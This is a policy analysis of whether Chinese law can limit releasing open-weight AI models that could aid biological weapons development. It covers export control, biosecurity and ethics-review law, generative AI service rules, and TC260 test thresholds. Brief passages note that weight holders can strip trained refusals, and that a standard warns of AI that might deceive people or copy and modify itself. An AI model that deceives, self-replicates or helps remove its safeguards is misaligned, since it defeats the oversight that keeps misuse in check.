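# China's promotion of open-source AI and its treatment of weapons misuse risk

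## Open weights, biological misuse and the kinds of Chinese rules

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish many of their AI models as files that anyone can download, and China's government encourages them to. In official documents on AI safety, Chinese standards bodies also warn that open models could spread beyond anyone's control and that someone could use AI to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Both policies are relevant when a developer decides whether to publish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Whether any Chinese rule limits that decision because of the model's biological capabilities depends largely on the kind of document the rule appears in. Chinese authorities issue laws, standards, guidance and plans on the same subjects, and only some of these are binding on companies.

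### What a developer gives away with the weights

The model behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's output, so they hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

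Chinese policy usually calls models with published weights open source (*kaiyuan*), a term that implies the training code and data are public too. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), notes that most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data. It describes several levels of access. At the most closed level, the company keeps the model to itself. At more open levels, it lets people use the model through an app, or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the company's servers. Some companies also let customers train the model further on those servers. In all these cases the weights stay with the company. At the next level, the developer posts the weights for download, with or without the code and data.

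That last step changes who controls the model. Every request to a hosted service passes through machines that the company runs, so the company can filter questions and answers, watch for misuse, close accounts and correct a fault for all users at once. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that the American company Anthropic found people using its hosted model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. The developer of a downloaded model would probably never have known, because the model runs on the user's own hardware. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) made a similar distinction in the export controls on advanced AI that it proposed in October 2026. Shivam reported in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) that the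 controls would cover the core technology of certain advanced models but not access through APIs, websites and apps.

A developer cannot take back model weights after releasing them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the files, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep them and repost them elsewhere. The developer also cannot make people install a corrected version.

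Safeguards are just as hard to enforce. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can change that behaviour. Filters that run on the company's own servers are not included in the release. Licence terms also offer little help. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

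A developer can provide some protection before release by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this resisted later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed the durable removal of dangerous knowledge from open models as a research problem. Timing matters to regulators because, once a model has been uploaded, they can punish the developer but cannot retrieve the model.

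None of this makes open release a mistake in general. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let universities, small firms and poorer countries build on work they could not afford to do themselves. A hospital can run such a model without sending patient data to anyone, and outside researchers can look for flaws that the developer missed. The argument is over which models are too dangerous to release. One common test is marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology. The test is sensible, but Bengio and colleagues note that many releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each adds only a little. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes the decision to release as resting on each developer's own judgement, with no shared standard.

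### Two sources of biological concern

A general language model, the kind behind a chatbot, can explain a laboratory procedure and help a user work out why it failed. Troubleshooting matters more, because much of what a biologist knows comes from practice and isn't in textbooks. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model since overtaken by newer ones, beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

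Experts disagree about how much this helps a would-be attacker. Sceptics argue that even with the knowledge, a novice would still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and do difficult work by hand. Experiments comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet have had mixed results. Early ones found little or no effect, but their samples were small and the models were soon out of date. A later one, using models without safeguards, found that they helped substantially. These experiments generally use harmless stand-in tasks because laws and treaties restrict work on real weapons, so even a clear result is only indirect evidence of whether a model would help someone make one.

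Biological AI models raise a different concern. They are trained on protein or genome sequences, and they predict what a sequence does or propose new ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes how researchers used protein models during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. An attacker could want the same predictions. But someone must still turn a design into physical DNA, so companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders as a further check. Many designs also fail in the laboratory. Researchers have used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus, but it infects bacteria, not people.

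These models are usually open already. Bengio and colleagues report a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A separate survey of 375 tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

A rule written for one kind of model can easily miss the other. Lists of forbidden questions suit a chatbot, but the user of a protein model may enter a sequence instead of a question. Biological AI models also tend to be much smaller than the leading language models, so a threshold based on size may not cover them. The two kinds are not fully separate, however, because general models can now operate specialised biological software for users who could not have run it themselves.

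### Who issues Chinese rules, and which ones bind

Five bodies recur in Chinese policy on open models:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and AI services offered to the public.
- MOFCOM runs export controls.
- TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drafts technical standards and publishes guidance.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, draws up economic plans and steers investment.
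- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) directs research policy and works with MOFCOM on the list of technologies under export control.

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the ranking of China's legal documents. The Congress, China's parliament, and its Standing Committee pass laws, and only a law can create a crime. Below laws are the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, and below those are the rules that ministries and similar bodies issue. Under Article 91, a ministry may not add to anyone's duties without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order.

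Technical standards fall under a separate statute, the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Companies must meet mandatory standards (prefixed GB), while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones (GB/T).

| Instrument | Example | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Export Control Law | Fines and other penalties; prosecution if the act is a crime |
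| State Council regulation | Regulations on the Export Control of Dual-Use Items | Administrative penalties, within limits that laws set |
| Ministry rule | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), from the CAC and other bodies | Orders and penalties for which higher law gives grounds |
| Mandatory standard | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | A ban on offering the product or service, civil liability and penalties |
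| Recommended standard | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services | Usually nothing, unless the company has declared that it complies or a regulator relies on the standard |
| TC260 guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework | No penalty |
| Action plan | The State Council's "AI Plus" plan (2025) | No penalty for a company, though officials answer to their superiors for results |
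| Draft for comment | Proposed additions to the technology export catalogue (October 2026) | Nothing, until the issuing body adopts it |

A document's title can mislead readers about whether it is binding. China's catalogue of dual-use items, which are goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses, is only a list, but it binds exporters because higher-ranking instruments give it legal force. ChemRadar (2026), a website that follows chemicals regulation, traces its legal basis from the Export Control Law through the State Council's regulations to a 2005 order on licences. Some ministry announcements are also binding. On 29 June 2026 MOFCOM (2026) used one to ban exports of dual-use items to 20 Japanese entities and to require exporters to stop even deals already under way.

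Recommended standards can also have legal force. The Standardization Law requires companies to publicly name the standards they follow. A company whose product or service falls short of those standards is liable in civil law, even if the standards are only recommended.

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and MOST proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export China prohibits or restricts, and they invited comments until 15 November. The bans and licences were only proposed, but the same announcement required exporters of the listed technologies to register before exporting, starting the day it was published, according to *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (National Law Review, 2026). The draft controls and the registration duty therefore have to be judged separately.

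Another limit is that an authority can usually stop a release only if developers must get a permit first, and only some bodies may create that requirement. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Licensing* (2019), laws and State Council regulations may create permits, while State Council decisions and local legislation have narrower powers to do so. A ministry may only fill in the details of a permit that already exists, so the CAC could not, on its own authority, make developers seek approval before they publish weights.

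Export control already has such a permit. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that under the Foreign Trade Law and the State Council's regulations on technology trade, companies may export technology freely unless the catalogue lists it as prohibited or restricted, and restricted technology needs a licence. When MOFCOM and MOST add an entry to the catalogue, they extend an existing permit to something new, which is a much shorter process than passing a new law.

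### Four conditions for a biological limit on release

A Chinese rule limits weight release on biological grounds only if it meets all four of these conditions.

1. It binds. The rule is in force, and a developer who ignores it breaks a legal duty for which a court or authority can impose a consequence. A recommended standard or an announcement counts only where a binding instrument gives it force. Private pressure from officials does not count, however well it works, because outsiders cannot check it.
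2. It applies to weight release. The duty covers the act of making weights available for public download, and not just the running of a service. An export rule can qualify, since people abroad can download a public file too, but only if its terms treat such a release as an export.
3. Its trigger is biological. The duty arises because of what the model can do in biology, including any help it could give towards a biological weapon. The rule may name the ability itself, a score on a biological test or a class of biological AI model. A threshold of size, computing power or general performance does not qualify, even if it happens to catch a model that is dangerous in biology.
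4. It can stop or condition the release. An authority can refuse permission, or the developer may not publish until it has met some requirement, such as a test or a safeguard. A duty only to register or report is not enough, and neither is a penalty for harm that follows later.

Suppose the State Council issued a regulation requiring developers to obtain MOST's written approval before publishing the weights of any model that scores above a set threshold on an official test of virology troubleshooting. MOST could refuse, and publishing without approval would bring a fine. This rule would pass because a State Council regulation is binding and can create a permit, the duty applies to publishing weights, the trigger is biological, and MOST can refuse before the weights are released.

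Suppose the CAC issued a ministry rule, based on an existing law, that required every company with a public chatbot to block answers that would help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. The CAC could suspend any service that failed to comply. The rule would be binding and its trigger would be biological, but it would fail the second condition because a company could shut down its chatbot and post the same model for download without having any obligations under the rule. It would also fail the fourth, because the power to suspend a chatbot would not let the CAC stop the release of the weights.

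## Biosecurity, ethics-review and dual-use export law, from 2002

China has regulated exports of dangerous biological material since 2002, long before any Chinese company published the weights of a capable AI model. It later added a general export control law, a biosecurity law and ethics review for research. None of these mentions model weights. But one clause of the export control law is broad enough that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) could argue it already covers releasing a model that would help someone make a biological weapon.

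### Biological exports, 2002 to 2024

The State Council's *Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Biological Agents and Related Equipment* (2002) took effect in December 2002. Anyone exporting an item on the attached list had to register with the foreign trade ministry, whose role now belongs to MOFCOM, and apply to it for a licence. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on National Implementation Measures* (2003) cites the regulations as one of the ways China meets its obligations under the Biological Weapons Convention.

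The State Council's attached list covered toxins, pathogens such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, genetic material linked to a pathogen's ability to cause disease, equipment such as small fermenters, and the technology for developing or producing them. The State Council defined technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". It exempted basic scientific research, the knowledge needed for an ordinary patent application, and anything in the public domain, meaning technology "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright did not count as a restriction.

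"Export" covered sales, gifts, exhibitions, assistance, services and any other transfer of technology to foreign countries. Giving something away could therefore count as an export, which matters for open-weight models because they are usually free to download.

The licence procedure depended on the exporter knowing the customer. Applicants had to submit a contract or similar document, technical specifications and certificates showing who would use the item and for what. The recipient had to promise not to use the item for biological weapons and not to pass it on without the Chinese government's consent. The ministry had 15 or 45 working days to decide, depending on which part of the list covered the item. Someone who exported without a licence faced prosecution or, in less serious cases, a fine of 50,000 to 250,000 yuan.

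Article 16 banned exports of unlisted biological items outright if the exporter knew or should have known that the recipient would use them "directly for the purpose of biological weapons". The ban therefore depended on a specific recipient's plan, and a developer who posts a file publicly would rarely know who the recipients are or what they plan to do.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs records an update to the list in 2006. The State Council repealed the regulations on 1 December 2024, so they can no longer limit a release. The rules that replaced them keep their definitions in slightly different words.

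### The Export Control Law and the 2024 regulations

The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) brought separate controls under one statute. It covers dual-use items, military products, nuclear items, and other goods, technologies and services related to national security or China's international obligations, along with related technical data. NPC Observer, a site that tracks Chinese legislation, lists the 2020 text as current.

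Under the law, a controlled item is exported when it is moved from China to somewhere abroad, or when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides it to a foreign person or organisation. Canada's Trade Commissioner Service, in *Understanding China's Export Control Law*, reads the second definition as covering transfers anywhere in the world. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *中国新出口管制框架*, adds that it may apply even inside China if ownership passes to a foreign party. A Chinese company that gave a controlled file to a foreign researcher in Beijing could therefore be exporting it.

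The State Council set out the procedure in its 2024 regulations, which took effect on 1 December that year. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated them as *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026). The exporter applies to MOFCOM, which normally has 45 working days to grant or refuse a licence. The definition of export again includes transfers through donation, exhibition, cooperation or assistance.

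Penalties are much higher than in 2002. The National People's Congress set fines for exporting without a licence at five to ten times the illegal turnover if that turnover is at least 500,000 yuan, and at 500,000 to 5 million yuan (roughly $74,000 to $735,000) if it is lower or there is none. A company that gave its weights away would fall into the second group. MOFCOM can also order a serious offender to suspend business, and unlicensed export can be a crime.

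The law also allows fines for intermediaries that knowingly provide delivery, e-commerce platforms or "other services" for an illegal export. A site that hosts model files might be covered, but only if it knew the developer was breaking the law.

### What the control list covers

Alongside the 2024 regulations, MOFCOM published a unified list that replaced the lists attached to the older instruments. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Releases Consolidated Dual-use Items Control List* (2024), a law firm's commentary, reports that MOFCOM called this a consolidation and denied widening the scope of control. The list covers only specific items, although the law can also require a licence for some unlisted ones.

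The biological entries in MOFCOM's unified list look much like those of 2002. They cover human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins, genetic material connected with disease, and equipment for processing biological material. Separate entries cover the technology for developing, producing or using these items. The same parts of the list also have software headings, but those entries concern things like composite materials and machine tools. None concerns biology, so the list does not name biological AI models.

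A regulator could still try to fit an AI model under the technology entries. MOFCOM defines technology as specialised information and knowledge needed to develop, produce or use a product, and its definition of development starts with design. A model trained to design more dangerous versions of a listed virus might hold such information. The list's mention of "models" as a form of technical data is weak evidence that it covers AI. The Chinese word is now used for AI models, but it was already in the 2002 list, next to blueprints and formulae. The form of the data matters less than whether it contains specialised information about a listed item.

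The argument is much weaker for a general language model, which may have learned a good deal about dangerous viruses, but only along with everything else in its training. If such incidental knowledge were enough to require a licence, a library of biology textbooks would need one too.

MOFCOM exempts technology and software that are in the public domain. It also has an exemption for software based on whether shops sell it without restriction and whether users can install it without much help. Squire Patton Boggs point out that the wording does not make clear whether a product must meet both tests or only one. The public-domain exemption is the most important one for open-weight models, but it has two problems.

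One difficulty with the exemption is timing, because it covers technology and software that are already in public use. Once a model has been online for a month, someone who sends a copy abroad can plausibly rely on the exemption. The developer's first upload is harder to classify. The weights were secret until then, so on a literal reading the exemption does not cover the upload. A developer could reply that things enter the public domain only when somebody publishes them, and that a literal reading might also require a virologist to get a licence to publish new findings about a listed pathogen. The exemption for basic research would help the virologist, but it would help a company less if its model had a practical purpose.

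Licence terms could also affect whether a developer qualifies for the exemption for public technology. Technology counts as public only if others are free to extend its use, apart from copyright limits. A developer that lets people do anything with its weights fits this definition better than one that forbids military or other harmful uses. Trying to prevent misuse could therefore weaken a developer's claim to the exemption, which would be an odd result.

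### The case that the catch-all clause covers weights

Article 12 of the Export Control Law has a catch-all clause that covers items that are not on any control list. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if it "knows, should know, or has been notified" by the authorities that the item may endanger national security, be used by terrorists, or be used to design, develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction.

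Suppose a Chinese developer tests a new model, finds that it can guide a novice through making a listed virus, and then uploads the weights to the American site Hugging Face. One could argue that the upload requires a licence.

1. The weights are technology, or at least technical data, and the clause covers unlisted goods, technologies and services of every kind.
2. The upload moves the weights out of China, so an export has arguably taken place before anyone downloads them. Offering them free is no defence, since donations count.
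3. The developer knows the risk from its own tests. If it had avoided testing in order to stay ignorant, the words "should know" might still apply.
4. The risk is one that the clause names, because biological weapons are weapons of mass destruction.
5. The developer therefore had to apply to MOFCOM before the upload, and MOFCOM could have refused.

The best support for this argument comes from comparing the 2020 law with the 2002 regulations. Under the 2002 regulations, the exporter had to know or have reason to know that the recipient *would* use the item directly for biological weapons, a requirement that an open release could hardly ever meet. The 2020 law drops that requirement. It is enough that the item *may* pose a risk, and the clause does not mention a recipient.

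### Recipients, ordinary uses and publication

The licence procedure still depends on knowing the recipient. In CSET's translation, a single-item licence permits one export to one end user. A general licence permits repeated exports to one or more end users, but the exporter must have a working compliance system and fairly stable customers. Both applications must include documents on the end user and intended use, and end users must promise not to pass the item to anyone else without permission.

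No developer could provide this for a public download, since it doesn't know who will take the file and open weights are meant to be passed on. If the clause does apply, the duty to seek a licence would therefore work as a ban, because MOFCOM would have no ordinary way to grant one. That could mean either that the drafters never intended the clause to cover publication or that a developer may not publish a dangerous enough model, and the wording allows both readings.

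General-purpose use is the more serious problem. Nearly every advanced technology *may* help someone build a weapon, and the clause sets no minimum for the likelihood or size of that help. Read literally, it would cover laboratory centrifuges, chemistry courses and most capable language models. Under the 2024 regulations, exporters are to consider an item's performance and main uses when deciding whether it is dual-use, and a chatbot's main uses are plainly civilian. MOFCOM would need some limiting test, such as marginal risk, which neither the law nor the regulations supply.

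China's own policy also makes the literal reading hard to defend. Chinese companies have published many models since the clause took effect in December 2020, with the government's encouragement. But that is weaker evidence about a model with a demonstrated ability to help make a pathogen, which is the only case where the argument has much force.

Export law does not cover domestic downloads. If a developer posted its weights on a Chinese site that only Chinese users could access, the weights would not leave the country or reach a foreigner, but a Chinese user could still misuse the model just as a foreign one could. Most open releases are worldwide, so this gap matters less for famous models than for a specialised biological model that a university shares with other Chinese laboratories.

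It is also unclear whether the exemption for public information applies to the catch-all clause, because the exemption appears in the notes to the control list and the clause covers items that are not on the list. If the exemption does not apply, a licence could be necessary for information that has been public for decades, which can hardly be right. If it does apply, the need for a licence again depends on whether the first upload is exempt.

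The law and the regulations do not settle these points or mention AI models or online publication. Squire Patton Boggs discuss public software at some length but not AI. The case for covering weights therefore depends on the wording of the clause, and no official interpretation in these texts supports it. A developer could ask MOFCOM, which must respond promptly to exporters who cannot tell whether an item is dual-use. The proposed controls of October 2026 do not settle the matter either, because they rest on the separate legal basis for technology trade.

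MOFCOM could remove some of the doubt, for example by notifying a particular developer that its model may help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would then have a clear duty to apply for a licence, regardless of what it should have known before the notice. It could still dispute that a public upload is an export, but uploading the model without a licence would be a considerable risk.

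Temporary control is a broader option. With approval from the State Council, and in some cases the Central Military Commission as well, MOFCOM may require export licences for an unlisted item for up to two years. The 2024 regulations allow two extensions, so control could last six years before MOFCOM had to lift it or add the item to the permanent list. MOFCOM could apply this power to models that score above a set level on a virology test, and could state that a public upload counts as an export. Such an announcement would meet all four conditions without a new statute. The catch-all clause alone does not meet them, because it gives developers no clear rule about which releases need permission.

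### The Biosecurity Law

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, is much broader, covering epidemics, laboratory safety, genetic resources, biotechnology research and the threat of biological weapons. An April 2024 amendment mainly moved oversight of human genetic resources from the Ministry of Science and Technology to the National Health Commission.

The law divides biotechnology research and development into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations established in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and they must first get approval or file a record with the authorities. High-security laboratories also need approval from health or agriculture authorities at provincial level or above for experiments on highly pathogenic microbes. Anyone who does prohibited biotechnology work faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or more if the illegal gains are large. Breaches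 of the safety rules for research carry fines from 20,000 yuan up to 2 million yuan in serious cases.

Whether any of these rules cover a biological AI model depends on what counts as biotechnology research. The law defines it to include work that uses science and engineering to understand, alter, synthesise or use living things. A company that trains a model on virus genomes is arguably trying to understand living things, and one that uses the model to design a virus fits the definition more closely. On a broad reading, some model development could need approval.

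The risk levels apply to research activities, and the law has no category for biological AI models as products. It requires approval to do the research, so a company that had lawfully trained its model would not need a second approval under this law to publish the weights.

The law also forbids making or acquiring biological weapons, or helping others do so. A developer who released a model to help an attacker would break that ban. But most concern about open weights is about developers who mean no harm, and the ban does not empower any authority to examine a model before its release. A more promising provision requires ministries to publish a list of organisms, toxins, equipment and technologies that could be used for bioterrorism or biological weapons, and to supervise the listed items. Ministries could add certain biological AI models to the list, but this would not stop anyone from publishing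 a model unless they also tied the listing to a permit.

### Ethics review

Ethics review applies to both life science and AI under trial measures that MOST and nine other bodies issued in 2023, which took effect that December. Institutions working in life science, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research touches on sensitive questions. The head of a project applies to the institution's own committee, which can approve the plan, demand changes or reject it. The committee later checks on approved projects and can suspend or end them.

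Outside experts must also review the committee's decisions on a short list of riskier activities. The list includes some synthetic biology work that creates new species, AI models able to sway public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. It has no entry for models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

A committee can prevent a release by stopping the project before a model exists. It might also approve a project on condition that the weights stay private. The measures call for AI models to be controllable, and a developer gives up control of weights when it publishes them. Still, the measures require no separate review at the moment of release, and the developer's own committee would make the decision. The measures also leave penalties largely to other laws. Their practical effect on publication therefore depends on how strictly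 each company polices itself.

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited comments on draft ethics measures for AI. The draft followed the same model of internal committees, with expert review for riskier projects. The licensing law barred ministries from using such measures to create a new permit for releasing weights.

The table applies the four conditions to each instrument.

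| Instrument | Binds? | Applies to weight release? | Biological trigger? | Can stop or condition release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological export regulations (2002) | No, repealed in December 2024 | Never settled | Yes | Yes, through a licence, while in force |
| Export Control Law and 2024 regulations, biological entries on the list | Yes | Doubtful, as no entry names AI models | Yes | Yes, through a licence |
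| Export Control Law, catch-all clause | Yes | Unsettled, and never for purely domestic release | Yes, where the risk is a biological weapon | Yes, if the clause applies |
| Biosecurity Law | Yes | No | Yes | No, though authorities can stop some research |
| Ethics-review measures (2023) | Yes, with penalties mostly from other laws | No separate duty at release | Only in part | Only through the developer's own committee or expert review of the project |
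| Draft AI ethics measures (August 2025) | Not as a draft | No separate duty at release | No, ethical risk in general | Only through review of the project |

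## Early support for open source and the rules for public AI services, 2017 to 2025

China's export and biosecurity laws do not mention AI models. Its AI policies encouraged companies and universities to share their technology, and from 2023 the government also regulated AI services offered to the public. These service rules are strict about what chatbots produce but hardly affect the publication of model weights. One official document from 2024 mentioned biological weapons but did not require anyone to test for them, and the national standard that followed in 2025 does not mention them.

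### Open source in national plans

The State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, according to the *Full Translation* (2017) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project. George Washington University's *China AI Strategy* lists "Open-Source and Open" among the plan's four basic principles and summarises that principle's aim as more sharing between industry and academia. An earlier plan, published in English by CSET as *Internet Artificial Intelligence Three Year Action and Implementation Plan*, backed open-source software and hardware platforms, as well as chips, sensors and operating systems.

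Open source in these plans mostly meant code and tools. In 2017 no developer had a language model that could guide someone through laboratory work, so the planners had little reason to ask whether publishing a model might be dangerous.

The 14th Five-Year Plan (translated as Xinhua's *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan*, 2021) was the first national five-year plan to mention open source. It backed open-source communities and encouraged companies to open up their software code and hardware designs. TechRadar's *China set to embrace open source in new software push* reports that the industry ministry then set a more specific goal in a software plan, which was to have "two or three open source communities with international influence". The ministry complained that China had too few open-source foundations, a weak open-source culture and too little control over the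 technology underlying its software.

The last complaint helps explain why open source appealed to planners. A foreign supplier can stop selling a product or refuse to renew a licence, but it cannot take back code that a Chinese company already holds. Released model weights cannot be taken back either, which appeals to a country worried about its supply of technology but also makes a dangerous release impossible to undo. The plans addressed only the benefit. They set goals for officials and created no duties for developers, and the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 extended the same support to open models.

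### The 2023 Interim Measures step by step

China's main rules for chatbots and similar services are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The CAC published a draft for comment in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other regulators on 10 July (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023). The rules took effect on 15 August.

A company can work out what it owes by taking the main articles in turn.

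1. *Does it offer a service to the public?* Article 2 applies the Measures to the use of generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with text, images, audio, video or other content. It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. A bank that uses a model only for its own staff is therefore outside the Measures.
2. *Is it the provider?* Article 22 defines a provider as any person or organisation that uses the technology to offer the service, including through an API.
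3. *What does every provider owe?* It must use data and foundation models (large general models that others can adapt) from lawful sources. It must also keep illegal content out of the service, label generated images and video, and handle complaints. If it finds users doing something illegal, it must warn them or restrict their access, keep records and report to the authorities.
4. *Could the service influence public opinion?* Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" also needs a security assessment, and its provider must file its algorithms with the CAC.
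5. *What happens after a breach?* Regulators apply the penalties in existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws provide none, they can issue warnings and order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

The final scope is narrower than that of the CAC's April draft, which covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a commentary by the consultancy PwC, notes that the final text dropped "develops" and covers only those who serve the public directly, while the draft had also covered indirect provision. Under the draft, a regulator could have argued that a laboratory releasing open weights serves the public indirectly when other companies build chatbots on its model. The final wording makes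 that argument much harder.

Filing is also different from getting a permit. Under Article 23, providers need a permit only where a law or State Council regulation requires one, which fits the general limits on ministries' power to create permits. The CAC could still hold up a company's service if it considered the filing inadequate, but the company could publish the model's weights separately.

Services require assessment and filing if they can influence public opinion. A popular chatbot that can shape public debate therefore has to file even if it cannot help with biology, while a protein model that a few dozen laboratories download and run on their own machines does not, even if it can redesign a virus. Even if a protein sequence could count as "other content", the developer would still have to be running a public service, and a specialist tool has little to do with social mobilisation.

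### From posted weights to a public chatbot

Suppose a university laboratory in Shanghai trains a general language model and posts the weights on the American site Hugging Face. A company in Hangzhou downloads them, trains the model further and offers it to the public in China as a chatbot.

| Stage | What the laboratory owes under the Measures | What the company owes under the Measures |
|---|---|---|
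| Training the original model | Nothing, as it offers no public service | Nothing |
| Posting the weights | Nothing, on the more natural reading | Nothing |
| Trying out the model in-house | Nothing | Nothing |
| Preparing the chatbot | Nothing | Lawful data and models; a security assessment and filing if the service could influence opinion |
| Running the chatbot | Nothing | Labelling, complaint handling, and action against illegal content and use |
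| After a serious breach | Nothing | Correction, possible suspension and penalties under other laws |

The laboratory's legal position is debatable only when it posts the weights. Providers include those who offer services through APIs "and other means", so a regulator could claim that a download page counts. But weights generate nothing until someone runs them, and downloaders do that on hardware the laboratory does not control. The Measures also require providers to sign agreements with registered users and stop illegal output. These duties assume that the provider runs the system, and a laboratory that only posts files could not carry out most of them.

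If it put a public demonstration of the model online for users in mainland China, it would become a provider and owe the same duties as the company. The best-known Chinese developers are usually providers, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI run chatbots as well as publishing weights. Their models may well have gone through an assessment, but only because the companies run services. The Measures do not require them to finish the assessment before they post the weights, or to assess a version that they publish but never offer as a service.

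If a user asks the Hangzhou chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus as a weapon and the company notices, it must act against the user and report the matter. It can also retrain its own copy of the model to refuse such requests. But anyone can still download and run the original weights, which these steps do not change.

Hosting the website abroad makes little difference. Under Article 20, if a service from outside the mainland breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against it, such as blocking access. If the CAC managed to treat the download page as a service, it could use this power to keep mainland users off it. People elsewhere could still download the weights, as could anyone in China who found another copy.

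### The tests behind the security assessment

Article 17 requires an assessment but doesn't say what counts as passing. TC260 supplied the detail in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says the document sets a clear standard for the assessment. TC260 cannot fine companies for ignoring it. But the document calls for companies to carry out its assessment when they file and to submit the report, so a company that wants a smooth filing has good reason to follow it.

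The assessment centres on 31 risks, which TC260 sorts into five groups:

- eight kinds of content against "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and health
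- two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services such as medical advice

Companies check samples of their training data and the model's answers against this list. They also test whether the model refuses the questions it should and answers ordinary ones.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
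| Training data, checked with software | 10% of the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers, checked by people, by keyword and by a classifier | 1,000 questions for each method | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The company builds its own banks of test questions. TC260 recommends at least 2,000 questions for testing answers, covering all 31 risks, and at least 500 that the model should refuse. The refusal questions need to cover only the 17 risks in the first two groups, and TC260 recommends at least 20 for each. A separate bank holds questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects such as Chinese culture, history, religion and gender, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject.

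The company may carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside body. If it does the work in-house, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance must sign the report. If the model falls short on one provision, the report states that it meets the requirements in part, and the company explains what it has done and how it plans to improve.

TC260 defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any other processing, so filters added afterwards should not count towards the test results. The results therefore give some information about the weights themselves, which is useful for judging open models. But the company tests the model with its trained refusals intact, and does not have to test how it behaves after someone has removed them.

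### Biological and chemical weapons in the 2024 text

TC260-003 addresses weapons in section 4, its general provisions. Providers "shall pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI and be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy and modify itself. They are also to focus on the risk that someone will use generative AI to write malware or "create biological or chemical weapons". The section does not mention nuclear weapons.

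Nobody has to test for this, because the assessment covers only sections 5 to 8 and the weapons sentence is outside them. A company could report that it met every requirement without showing that it had considered biological weapons. The list of 31 risks does not mention weapons of any kind either.

A careful company could include questions about biological weapons under a broader heading. The list includes the promotion of terrorism, harm to national security and other content that the law prohibits, and the Biosecurity Law forbids helping others to make biological weapons. An assessor could reasonably expect a few questions on pathogens under the last of these headings. But the company chooses the questions, and it could fill every heading without asking about biology.

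Even a company that included such questions could pass with a model that answered all of them. If 20 of the 500 questions in its refusal bank were about making pathogens, and its model answered those 20 but refused the other 480, the refusal rate would be 96%, just above the pass mark. An average like this is an adequate test where a single bad answer causes limited harm, as with an insult or a false rumour, but a poor one for rare requests that could have catastrophic results, because a high overall score can hide complete failure in one subject.

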